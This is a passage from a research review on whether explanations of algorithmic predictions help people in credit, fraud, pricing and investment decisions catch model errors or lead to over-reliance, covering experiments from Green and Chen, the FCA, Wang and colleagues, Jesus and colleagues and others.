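The formula works reasonably well for ordinary flats. It values a flat with one bedroom, one bathroom and 788 square feet at $878,000. To test whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented a flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula values it at $1,516,000, because it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms and ignores how unusual they are in a one-bedroom flat.

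In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats, learning the actual price after each one, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The strange flat was one of the last two. People who could see the formula stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not, so their estimates were worse. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, had the same result. The two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed the model on a less unusual case, a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

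Seeing the formula did not improve decisions about ordinary flats either. People would have done better on average by accepting the model's predictions, but those who saw the simple formula followed them no more closely than those who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. The formula did help them guess what the model would predict.

Being able to predict the model's output may have made participants' own estimates worse. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own estimate, and their guess stayed on the screen. Those who knew the formula could work out the model's inflated price for the strange flat, so they saw a high number while making their own estimate. Those who didn't know it tended to guess too low, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout.

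The third experiment changed the order. A thousand people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they heard anything about a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who could see the formula were no worse at correcting the model's large mistakes than people who could not. Perhaps they had already noticed the odd layouts when making their first estimates.

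The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested attention more directly. Participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, and half saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who could see the formula again made worse estimates when there was no warning, so the guessing step cannot fully explain the effect. The warning led people to depart further from the inflated predictions whether or not they could see the formula, and seeing it no longer made a statistically significant difference.

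The researchers conclude that too much information probably kept people from noticing the odd layouts. The warning shows that people can correct a mistake once somebody points out the cause, but not why they overlooked it. The amount of information is not a very good explanation, because the formula with eight facts was much longer than the one with two, yet the number of facts had no strong effect on whether people caught the large mistakes.

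Another possibility, suggested by a pilot study, is that participants started valuing flats the way the model did. After they saw the simple formula applied to earlier flats, their first estimates for new ones were already closer to the model's predictions, which they had not yet seen. Someone who has adopted a model's method will find it hard to criticise the model. This explanation is closer to the confirmatory hypothesis than to the one about salience.

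Belton and colleagues cite this work in support of salience, but the strange apartment is more like their missing-factor case, because the facts about it were right and the model ignored something that mattered. In both studies, people who saw more of the model's logic were less likely to correct a mistake in it. Seeing the same result with credit refusals and apartment prices makes it more believable than either study would alone. The evidence on confidence is less consistent. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple formula were slightly more confident in the model's predictions, but there was no significant difference in the second.

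The researchers suggest three remedies: warning people about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone asks for it. A lender could adapt the second by asking applicants to confirm the facts and say what else matters about their finances before showing them how the algorithm used those facts. The FCA experiment did not try this.

### How far the credit results carry

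Every group in the FCA experiment received an explanation, because the researchers thought they would learn little by asking people to judge a decision without any information about how the lender had made it. That is reasonable, but it means the study only compares explanations with each other. It can't show that an applicant would be better off with no explanation, and the control group, which had the longest list of data, did best.

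A more serious problem is that three of the four refusals were wrong, while the only approval was correct. Somebody who accepted the approval and challenged every refusal without reading anything would have scored 80%, almost as high as the control group and at least as high as the other three groups. People clearly didn't do this, since about 94% accepted the correct refusal. But suspicious people would still tend to score higher, and the correct refusal was easy to recognise because the applicant had four debt collections and a card balance near the limit. It is therefore hard to say whether the control group judged better or was just readier to object. An experiment with a correct refusal that looked harsh could separate the two explanations.

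Real lenders presumably make far fewer mistakes than this. Suppose five in every 100 refusals are wrong because the algorithm has left out an important factor. At the rates in the table, two or three of those five applicants would object after a data-centric explanation, and one or two after a data-centric explanation combined with the rule. With either explanation, about six of the 95 correctly refused applicants would not accept the decision. Overall accuracy would differ by only one point, but a wrongly refused applicant's chance of objecting would still fall from 51% to 31%. Both rates might be lower in practice, because people who rarely come across mistakes have less reason to look for them.

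The judgement that the one-factor and missing-factor refusals were wrong also depends on the researchers' views and their simplified credit model, because the applicants were invented and have no repayment records to check. Almost half of the control group did not challenge the missing-factor refusal, and they may have been right. The applicant had recently paid late, was using 80% of her limit and had paid off only 2% of her credit, so a cautious lender might refuse her whatever she earned. The false-data result is less open to doubt, because a refusal based on a debt collection that never happened is clearly wrong.

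Finally, the participants were only role-playing as applicants. A real applicant knows her own finances without reading a profile, sees one decision instead of five, and badly wants the credit. She might check the facts more carefully than a panel member earning a small bonus, or she might challenge a correct refusal out of annoyance. Professionals may differ from both groups, since loan evaluators in the field experiment made better overrides after seeing the algorithm's reasons.

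### Giving applicants something to test

No direct replication of the FCA experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Several conceptual papers from 2026 are relevant to its results and express doubt that better wording would be enough.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that even an explanation people understand perfectly gives them weak grounds for a challenge. They have to combine it with their own intuition about what should matter, and the most they can conclude is that the model makes mistakes somewhere among cases like theirs, as most models do. In the one-factor case, a rule that refuses everybody with a debt collection will surely turn away some high earners who would have repaid, but this does not show that the applicant earning £180,000 is one of them. If her intuition about income is wrong, she cannot tell from the explanation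 whether the refusal was correct. On this argument, participants who let that refusal stand were not necessarily gullible.

The FCA experiment did not include counterfactual explanations, which *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. In the false-data case, the explanation "with no debt collections, we would have accepted you" would have worked, because it points directly to the false entry. But if the lender's model also used income, the lender might truthfully tell the same applicant that she would have qualified if she earned £10,000 more a year. She would then have no reason to suspect a false debt collection on her file.

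*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes giving applicants a right to test the decision instead. They could change the inputs, see whether the outcome changes, and use the results as evidence in an appeal, without the lender revealing how the model works internally. The applicant in the one-factor case could lower her income from £180,000 to £18,000 and learn from the unchanged outcome that the algorithm had not used it. If she removed the debt collection, she would be accepted. She could take both results to a human reviewer, who would still have to decide whether income ought to count. It is an open question whether ordinary applicants would think to try this. Researchers could find out using the FCA's five applications, by giving one group a form they can alter instead of a table.

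## Do explanations help loan officers and fraud analysts override the model?

Explanations have helped some professionals better judge when to override a model, but not in every setting. In a field experiment with loan evaluators, showing the algorithm's reasons led to better final decisions when evaluators had a lot of information about the applicant, and to worse ones when they had little. Two studies of working fraud analysts, from 2021 and 2022, produced no solid evidence that explanations helped. Whether explanations help seems to depend largely on whether the professional has other information to check them against.

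### Loan evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons

The main experiment is reported in *The Power of Disagreement*, which Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu published in *Management Science* in 2026. Evaluators first decided on each loan application alone, then saw the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had (limited or rich) and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale, the main signals behind its recommendation. The final decisions were better than those of the evaluators or the algorithm alone, both at approving the right applicants and at refusing the right ones.

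*To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Lu's summary of his research, reports that showing the model's rationale increased the gain from collaboration when information was rich and reduced it when information was limited. A lender that tested explanations only on files with limited information would have concluded that they do harm.

The rationale made overrides more selective but hardly more frequent. Lu told ASU News that the collaboration reduced rejections of qualified borrowers without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

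Overriding more often can easily do harm. Suppose an algorithm is wrong in 80 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and suspicious evaluators override it 200 times. Even if 60 of those overrides correct mistakes, the other 140 create new ones. Excessive disagreement also made decisions worse in the experiment.

In *1 + 1 > 2?*, a companion field experiment by Lu and Zhang, evaluators at a microlending platform in China saw either 12 standard items of information about an applicant, such as income and payment history, or those plus about 60 more, including phone use, online shopping and how often the applicant visited shopping malls. The default rates come from *Better together* (2025), an article published by Arizona State University's W. P. Carey School of Business, where Lu works.

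| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, with the larger file | 10.6% |
| Algorithm alone, with the larger file | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the algorithm, its explanations and the larger file | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the algorithm. It cut the default rate by 5.4 percentage points compared with evaluators who had the same file, and adding evaluators who could see its explanations cut the rate by another 2.1 points. But a lender can also reduce its default rate by refusing more people. *The Power of Disagreement* is more convincing because it counts correct approvals as well as correct denials.

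With only the 12 standard items, the default rate was 2.5 percentage points lower when evaluators had the algorithm's advice and an explanation of it than when they worked alone. This is consistent with the finding that explanations did harm on thin files, because the advice alone could account for the whole gain.

Explanations also narrowed a gender gap. The algorithm relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and evaluators who saw the explanations tended to correct the resulting bias. Lu and other colleagues found in separate work that human microloan evaluators favoured female applicants, so part of the correction could be the evaluators' own bias offsetting the algorithm's.

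### How a contradictory explanation can expose an error

Wang and his co-authors found that simply thinking differently from the algorithm made evaluators disagree with it more but did not improve the results. Contradictions among the algorithm's own signals were more useful. An invented applicant illustrates one way a contradiction could help, assuming an average default risk of 0.12 and a lender that declines anyone above 0.20.

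1. The evaluator reads the file and decides to approve the loan.
2. The algorithm puts the risk at 0.24 and recommends declining. From the score alone, she learns only that they disagree. Since the algorithm is usually right, she should probably give way.
3. The screen lists the three largest factors: no missed payments at other lenders (−0.05), a steady income (−0.04) and frequent late-night purchases (+0.03). Together they would bring the risk down from 0.12 to 0.06, far below the cut-off.
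4. The other 0.18 must therefore come from dozens of smaller factors that the screen doesn't list. There is no single strong reason to decline, and the model may be counting one circumstance many times over.
5. She returns to the file to look for something that could affect many small inputs at once. She finds that the applicant has just moved to another city for a job, which changed her shopping, travel and phone use in the same month. The evaluator keeps to her original decision.

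If the largest factors had been two missed payments and a large debt, the explanation would have supported the recommendation, and the evaluator would have needed a specific fact to justify overriding it. Evaluators who reason this way will override more doubtful recommendations and fewer sound ones, so their total number of overrides may not change.

This kind of contradiction can appear only when the screen leaves out some factors, because the contributions of all the factors in an additive attribution add up to the score. Inputs can also contradict each other. For example, if a high income lowers the predicted risk and a high loan-to-income ratio raises it, but the applicant wants only a small loan, somebody has probably entered one of the figures wrongly.

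A contradiction only suggests that the model is wrong. People who move cities and change their spending may really default more often, and the model may have learned this from thousands of cases. The evaluator needs more information to judge whether the model is right, which may be why the rationale backfired when files were thin. With 12 items to look at, she could notice that the reasons seemed odd but would have little chance of finding out why. The experiment does not establish that this was the cause.

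### Fraud analysts, 2021 and 2022

Fraud analysts at an online retailer had a harder job, because they saw mainly the payments that the model could not classify with confidence. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested three professional analysts, all experienced users of the retailer's fraud detection system, on real past transactions. The analysts worked first with the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation added too. Each explanation listed the six most important factors, in red if they raised the suspicion of fraud and green if they lowered it. Three methods produced these lists: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is designed for models built from decision trees.

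| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments blocked | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, analysts were about 25% faster but 11 percentage points less accurate, though the drop in accuracy was significant only by the researchers' fairly loose standard (p = 0.08). Half of the transactions in the sample were fraudulent, so an analyst who approved everything would have been right 50% of the time, almost as often as these professionals were with the score. Adding explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but none of the three explanation methods differed from the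 score alone by more than chance could explain.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that the score did harm because these payments were close to the model's decision threshold. A score near the middle of the range is little help in identifying which payments are fraudulent, but it may have encouraged analysts to stop reading sooner. Everyone worked with the data alone first, so practice could account for some of the increase in speed in later stages.

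The explanations may have made contradictions hard to use. One factor appeared in about 90% of LIME's lists, so analysts saw much the same reasons from case to case, and they rated LIME lowest for helping them decide faster. SHAP and TreeInterpreter varied more but shared only 53% of the factors they listed for the same transactions. An analyst could therefore see a contradiction in one method's list but not the other's, even though the model and score were the same.

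*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and retailer under more realistic conditions. It found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value.

One major change was the share of fraudulent payments, which was about 15% in the real review queue rather than 50%. With less fraud, blocking genuine payments becomes a much more common mistake and has a larger effect on accuracy. If the 2021 analysts had caught frauds and blocked genuine payments at the rates in the table, but with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and 78% to 80% with explanations. Explanations would then have ranked highest of the three, but approving every payment would have been 85% accurate. This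 is only a rough calculation, because the analysts might have behaved differently with fewer frauds, but it shows how much the ranking depended on the artificial 50% fraud rate.

The follow-up replaced accuracy with a measure of lost revenue, called percent dollar regret:

percent dollar regret = (losses from blocked genuine orders + losses from approved frauds) / revenue if every decision had been right

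For a blocked genuine order, the formula multiplies the order's value by the chance of losing the sale, then adds the customer's expected future spending multiplied by the chance of losing the customer. For an approved fraudulent order, it multiplies the order's value by a penalty factor that covers the lost goods, card company charges and the risk of attracting more fraud.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, even when some cost much more than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a customer whose legitimate $1,000 order is blocked has a 50% chance of abandoning it and a 20% chance of never coming back, and would otherwise spend another $2,000 in future. The expected cost of blocking the order is $1,000 × (0.5 + 0.2 × 2), or $900. If the penalty for fraud is three times the order's value, approving a fraudulent $20 order costs $60.

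Analysts in the follow-up could also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as in their normal work, whereas analysts in the 2021 study had to guess when they weren't sure. The follow-up also added two groups of cases with fake explanations, one random and one irrelevant. If real explanations help no more than fake ones, their content isn't helping the analyst, although having something extra to read might still make him pause. Each of the seven versions covered 500 transactions, compared with 200 or 300 in the earlier study.

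The two studies conflict less than the second paper suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues found a statistically significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but the earlier paper reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The follow-up mainly gives readers less reason to infer a benefit from that nonsignificant gain. It changed several features of the design at once, so nobody can say which mattered most. Results from three analysts at one retailer also don't rule out a benefit for other analysts or from other kinds of explanation. Both studies predate the fluent written explanations that language models now produce.

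### What loan officers know that the model doesn't

Chen and colleagues studied a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province whose AI decided all applications alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The lender then brought loan officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates made it harder to charge risky borrowers more, and partly because competition pushed it to lend to a wider range of small businesses. Both pressures gave it reason to want information that its model lacked.

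The AI now draws on over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The lender then randomly assigns an officer, who talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The study did not vary what officers saw about the AI's reasoning, so it provides evidence about private information but not about explanations.

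The researchers compared the profits on 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024 with estimates of what the lender would have made by following the AI. Officers lent more than the AI recommended (an average of about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at lower rates and for longer. Their loans made an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations, but their changes reduced the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

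Officers' notes showed what kinds of soft information they used: the prospects of the business, whether relatives would help with repayments, the story behind a lawsuit or a strange cash flow, and recommendations from existing clients. Each was associated with a larger contribution from the officer, worth roughly 0.2% to 0.5% of the amount lent. The human weaknesses the study measured often cost more. Signs of conflicting interests, such as coming from the same town as the borrower, were associated with a loss of about 0.6% to 1.0%, and signs of fatigue or distrust of the algorithm with a loss of 0.2% to 1.5%. One officer told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model".

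In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. This change in incentives made soft information add more value and conflicts of interest less harmful, but it made fatigue and distrust of the algorithm more harmful.

Miao Liu of Boston College raises a serious objection to the comparison with the AI in his discussion of the paper by Chen and colleagues. He points out that nobody observed the profit the lender would have made by following the AI. The researchers calculated it by assuming that each borrower would have been as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the actual terms.

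Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan, but the officer lends 160,000 and the borrower defaults. The borrower could have repaid the smaller loan, but the calculation assumes he would have defaulted on that too, so it leaves out most of the loss the officer caused. Liu adds that this assumption implies the AI's recommendations contain no extra information about default risk, which is odd for a system designed to assess risk.

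Chen and colleagues anticipate this objection, noting that very few borrowers in their sample failed to repay the principal and that the patterns were similar among loans with a low risk of default. This makes the findings about soft information more believable, but gives less support to the claim that officers add value on average. Most of the difference in profit came from loan size, and lending more will look profitable if the calculation assumes that larger loans don't increase the risk of default. The lender might have gained much of the same profit by setting the AI to recommend larger loans.

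Rejected applications are missing too, because Chinese privacy rules stop the lender from keeping them. The researchers say officers rarely reject someone the AI would approve, but Liu wants to see how often they do. If officers approve doubtful applicants mainly when they have heard something encouraging, the link between soft information and profit may partly reflect which loans end up in the data.

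A randomised experiment avoids some of these problems. Costello, Down and Mehta studied 428 lenders that give business customers time to pay for goods and rely on a machine-generated credit model. Half received extra freedom to depart from the model. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, this freedom led to a greater reduction in credit risk, especially for private firms with no social media accounts, presumably the clients the model had the least data about.

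An explanation could also help by prompting officers to collect more information. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* found that a machine learning model was much better than loan officers at analysing financial data, but that officers used striking figures, such as a sudden jump in cash flow, to decide where to ask more questions. If an explanation showed an officer at the Zhejiang lender that a drop in sales had raised the risk score, he could ask the owner about it during the call. He might learn that the shop had closed for repairs, which wasn't in the model's data. None of these studies tested this use of explanations.

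Some of this human advantage may be shrinking. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applications written with a language model. When the share was 15% to 30%, more qualified borrowers got loans and defaults did not rise. At 60% to 75%, the applications sounded too alike, and evaluators put in less effort, became more reluctant to approve loans and got worse results. A face-to-face conversation may hold its value better than a written statement, though the experiment didn't compare them.

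### How professional work differs from the consumer experiments

Professionals can draw on experience that the FCA's participants lacked. The participants had to guess whether a high income should outweigh a debt collection, whereas a loan officer has probably seen many such borrowers and may know how often they repay. Seeing many explanations also helps people recognise an odd one, because they learn what the usual ones look like.

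But expertise and practice are evidently not enough, because explanations didn't measurably improve the decisions of the fraud analysts, who were experienced, handled many cases and worked with real transactions. The loan evaluators also had a very accurate algorithm, whose occasional mistakes they could look for, and explanations helped them only when they had a detailed file. The retailer's model had already approved or rejected the easy payments, so its explanations of the rest may have contained little useful information.

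The studies of professionals use real outcomes, which makes them more relevant to a lender's profits, but those outcomes don't always show whether a decision was right. The FCA's researchers knew exactly which refusals were wrong because they had designed them that way. In real lending, a default may reflect bad luck, and the Zhejiang study had to estimate what the AI's loans would have earned. Professionals learn from the same imperfect evidence. A fraud analyst might hear within weeks that a cardholder has disputed a payment, but a loan officer may wait a year or more to see whether an override was sensible, and by then she has made hundreds more.

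Applicants and loan officers also have different kinds of private information. An applicant knows her own circumstances better than any officer, who has to ask about them. The officer may know how people in similar circumstances tend to repay, which the applicant does not. If an explanation includes a sudden fall in income, the applicant can say that she was on parental leave, and the officer can judge how much that should change the decision.

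## Do explanations make people follow wrong advice?

Explanations can make people follow AI advice more often whether or not it is right, but few experiments on financial decisions show this convincingly. A more consistent finding is that explanations do little to help ordinary users tell good advice from bad. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI* (2025), which covers tasks such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether feature-based explanations reduce over-reliance. A 2026 experiment on car prices examines more closely how explanations might increase over-reliance.

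### Car prices and an unreliable AI

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 200 people, run in March 2025. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. A group of 102 participants also saw a SHAP feature attribution with a small number of inputs, while the other 98 saw only the advice. No participant found out during the experiment whether their answers were right.

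The model was originally 98% accurate, which would have left almost no wrong advice to study. The researchers therefore altered some of its input data until it gave wrong advice on half of the cars, aiming for errors that people had a fair chance of noticing.

The study counted two kinds of switch: from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one (a *positive consultation*), and from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one (a *negative consultation*). In every other case, the advice makes no difference to the final answer.

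Switches of either kind were rare. The table shows the average number of switches per person over the twelve cars, calculated from the correlations in the paper.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches that improved a decision | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Switches that worsened a decision | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Net effect of the advice | −0.29 | −0.50 |

People who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches on average than people who did not, as critics of explanations would predict. But with 200 participants, a difference of this size would turn up by chance about one time in seven. The simplest comparison in the experiment therefore doesn't show that explanations caused over-reliance.

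### Scrutiny, trust and responsibility

The paper's main claim comes from a more elaborate analysis. After the twelve cars, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning (perceived transparency), how competent they thought it was, and how far they considered it responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings related to each other and to the switches. For harmful switches, the relationship with perceived transparency divides into three parts, apparently measured in standard deviations:

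−0.255 (direct) + 0.211 (through trust) + 0.217 (through responsibility) = +0.173

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it better made fewer harmful switches. The study attributes this direct effect to closer scrutiny, since people who can see what information the AI used may notice when it used the wrong information.

The other two parts have the opposite effect. People who felt they understood the AI also tended to think it competent, and people who thought it competent gave up more of their right answers. People who felt they understood the AI also tended to see the result as the AI's doing, and a person who feels less responsible for a decision has less reason to check it. Together, these two effects outweighed the benefit of scrutiny.

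Each step in this account is plausible, but the researchers randomly assigned explanations, not the feeling of understanding, and explanations raised that feeling only modestly. Participants also gave their ratings after finishing the task, so someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times might well have then decided that the AI must be competent. In that case, the switching would have produced the trust.

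The evidence for scrutiny is particularly indirect, because nobody measured how carefully people checked anything. Perceived transparency and trust were also strongly correlated (0.77), which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. Without the adjustment for trust and responsibility, people who felt they understood the AI better made slightly *more* harmful switches. The protective effect appears only after the adjustment and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

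According to the abstract, comparable effects also did not emerge for helpful switches. None of the separate routes from perceived transparency to helpful switches was significant, but the total relationship was +0.174, about the same as for harmful switches. In numbers of decisions, a person one standard deviation above average on perceived transparency made about 0.17 more helpful switches and 0.24 more harmful ones. This looks more like a general willingness to switch than a particular tendency to follow wrong advice.

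A general willingness to switch is enough to explain why harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones. Suppose people's first answers were right for 60% of the twelve cars, or 7.2 cars. An AI that was wrong on half the cars would then contradict 3.6 right answers and 2.4 wrong ones. If people switched to the AI's answer in 27% of these disagreements, with no idea whether it was right, they would change 1.0 right answers to wrong ones and correct 0.6 wrong answers, which are the averages in the experiment.

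If the AI were right about 80% of the cars, the same people would have 1.4 chances to change a right answer to a wrong one by following its advice, and 3.8 chances to change a wrong answer to a right one. Switching to the AI's answer equally often would then gain them about 0.65 right answers instead of losing them 0.3. Whether extra reliance does harm therefore depends heavily on how good the advice is, and few lenders would knowingly use a model that is no better than a coin toss. The experiment is more relevant to cases where even a good model's advice may be little better than a guess, such as payments near a fraud threshold.

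### Predicted profits and friendly text

Some kinds of explanation may be more persuasive than others. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, a pilot study from 2022, asked 121 lay people whether to lend money to each of twelve applicants on Lending Club, a US platform on which individuals lent to one another. An AI made a recommendation for each applicant, and four of the twelve recommendations were wrong.

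One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw how important each input was to the model, and a third saw the profit or loss that the model predicted for each option. A predicted profit persuades a lender because it shows what she could gain, but it doesn't help her check the prediction.

| What people saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
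| Recommendation only | 79.8% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| With importance of inputs | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |
| With predicted profit | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |

Showing predicted profits seemed to increase reliance on the advice by 4 percentage points when it was right and by 9 points when it was wrong. Accuracy barely changed because the small gain on each of the eight applications with right advice roughly cancelled the larger loss on each of the four with wrong advice. But with about 40 people in each group, the increase in reliance on wrong advice could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14).

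Most of the increase came from recommendations not to lend. When the screen showed a predicted loss, people followed the advice 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the same applications with no explanation. The researchers had expected this, because people generally dislike losses more than they like equal gains. If the pattern is real, showing a predicted loss would lead staff to refuse some good borrowers, and the lender would not see the mistake in its records.

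Showing people how much each input mattered to the model had almost no effect on over-reliance, but this was a weak form of explanation. It described the model as a whole, so people saw the same percentages for every applicant and couldn't use them to tell when a particular recommendation was wrong.

Explanations tailored to the person don't necessarily do better. European rules require sellers to explain a life insurance recommendation in terms of the client's own characteristics, so that the client can make a fully informed decision. *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts* (Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell, 2023) tested such explanations in a large experiment in France, using a simplified robo-adviser that recommended life insurance plans. They improved neither understanding nor appropriate reliance compared with no explanation.

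Bertrand and colleagues compared a mostly visual explanation with a "dialogic" one that used more text. The dialogic version made people trust the recommendations more, sometimes to their detriment. A firm could comply with a rule requiring explanations and find that customers liked its friendly text, yet leave them no better at recognising an unsuitable plan.

### After the adviser makes a mistake

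Explanations may also affect how people react after seeing the AI fail. Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, tested this with a game in which 449 people ran an imaginary lemonade stand for real money. Each day, players saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, and decided how many cups to make. From the third day, an adviser suggested a number after they had decided, and they could take it or keep their own.

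All players received advice of the same quality, but the sentence that came with it differed between groups. Some players read only that "the algorithm" recommended, for example, six cups. Players who saw a feature-based version also read that the number came from several years of data on lemonade stands, the player's previous sales and market demand. Those who saw a performance-based version read about the years of data and that the recommendation was 90% certain. Other groups read about the data alone or were told that the adviser was a human expert.

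The advice was perfect for four days. On day 7, the forecast was sunny and the adviser recommended the maximum of ten cups, but nobody bought lemonade. The next day, the share of players who took the advice fell by 41%, from roughly 90% to 54%, in the group without an explanation. It fell by 16% in the group with the feature-based explanation and by 21% in the group with the performance-based one.

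The difference arises partly because the groups started from different levels. Players who read that the advice was 90% certain followed it most often at first (73%, against an average of 57% for the other versions), but by day 7 they were following it less than the group without an explanation, so their rate had less room to fall. On day 8, players with either of the two fuller explanations followed the advice more often than those without one, but the difference was significant only at a loose threshold (p < 0.10).

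In this game, continuing to follow the adviser was sensible. The weather forecast was wrong one day in five, and demand on day 7 was what a player might expect on a rainy day, so the adviser's mistake looked like the result of a wrong forecast. Its later advice was accurate again, so players who ignored it after one failure probably lost money.

The same steadiness would be harmful if the failure had revealed a bad model. Suppose nine advisers in ten are sound and give right advice 90% of the time, and the rest are faulty and right only half the time. An adviser that has been right four times and then wrong once still has about a 95% chance of being sound, so a player should keep following it. After two more mistakes in a row, that chance drops to about 43%. An explanation that reassures people equally after one mistake and after three keeps them from overreacting to the first, but it also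 encourages them to keep following an adviser that is probably faulty.

An investor faces the same problem with much less information. Her robo-adviser's portfolio may lose 15% in a year because markets fell, or because the system recorded her as adventurous when she is cautious. If markets fell, selling in a panic may be the worse mistake. If the system has her wrong, she should stop following its advice at once. A sentence about how much data the system uses would encourage her to stay in both cases, but a summary of the facts it holds about her could expose the error.

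Ben David and colleagues did not test a truly broken adviser, so their experiment can't show whether explanations would have kept people following one. The "90% certain" label gave players a reason to expect an occasional failure. Adoption fell no more with the feature-based label, which gave no such reason, and this suggests that some of the steadiness came from general reassurance. Lai and colleagues also warn that results from artificial tasks may not carry over to real ones, and selling lemonade differs greatly from choosing a pension.

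On the last day of the game, players had to say how much they would pay for further advice. Those whose algorithm came with any kind of explanation offered an average of 1.77 coins, compared with 1.01 coins for the algorithm without one, although the advice was equally good. A firm that sells financial advice can therefore have a commercial reason to add explanations that don't improve decisions.

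From day 11, players could use an "auto-pilot" that let the adviser decide without showing them its recommendation. Overall adoption, automatic or manual, rose from 66% to 94%, a much larger change than any explanation produced. Many people seemed happy to avoid the decision, even though the adviser had failed only four days earlier.

### Asking for the person's own estimate first

Designers can also change what people do before they see the advice. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared several such changes with an explanation. They asked 732 Mechanical Turk workers to each estimate the default risk of 40 loans from a set of 300 Lending Club loans with known outcomes. The workers answered in steps of 10 percentage points and earned more for better forecasts.

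The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six versions of the task. Each score is one minus the Brier score, so a perfect forecaster would score 1.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction, then the loan's outcome after each answer | 0.779 |
| Model's prediction only | 0.802 |
| Model's prediction already filled in as the answer | No significant difference from prediction only |
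| Model's prediction with an explanation | No significant difference from prediction only |
| Own estimate first, then the model's prediction | 0.813 |
| *The model by itself* | *0.823* |

The explanation listed the factors that had noticeably raised or lowered the predicted risk. It did not make forecasts significantly more accurate than the prediction alone. However, people who saw it gave the model more weight on the loans where its forecast turned out better (p = 0.006), which did not happen with any of the other versions. In a parallel experiment on whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, people who saw the same kind of explanation relied less on the better predictions. The loan result was the only favourable one among ten such tests, so it is weak evidence that the explanation helps.

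Asking people for their own estimate first gave the best results, but they were only slightly better than when people were shown the prediction alone. Green and Chen calculate that a lender could get the same benefit by showing the prediction alone and making the model 1.35% more accurate. In the parallel experiment, asking for an estimate first also produced the smallest racial disparities in how people responded to the model.

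Estimating first seems to have helped mainly because people learned from comparing their own figures with the model's. The estimates they made before seeing the model's prediction for each loan improved sharply after the first loan. These estimates averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model, and this gap made up about three-quarters of their total advantage over that group.

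Learning from real outcomes had the opposite effect. After seeing whether the first loan defaulted, many participants began to answer as if they had to guess the outcome rather than estimate its probability. In the group that received outcomes, answers of 0% became 2.8 times as common after the first loan. This habit lowers the expected score. If a loan has a 20% risk of default, a forecast of 20% has an expected score of 0.84, while a forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.80 because it does so badly when the borrower defaults. Participants seem to have learned more from the model's probabilities than from single outcomes, which are mostly noise.

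This suggests that a bank could have trainee loan officers estimate the risk on a series of old applications and then compare their figures with the model's. This is cheap and, unlike outcome feedback, doesn't require waiting a year for loans to mature. But the officers may also learn to repeat the model's errors. The apartment-price experiments suggested that people who have adopted a model's approach may find its mistakes harder to see. A saver or credit applicant who makes only one decision gets no practice, so she would probably benefit much less.

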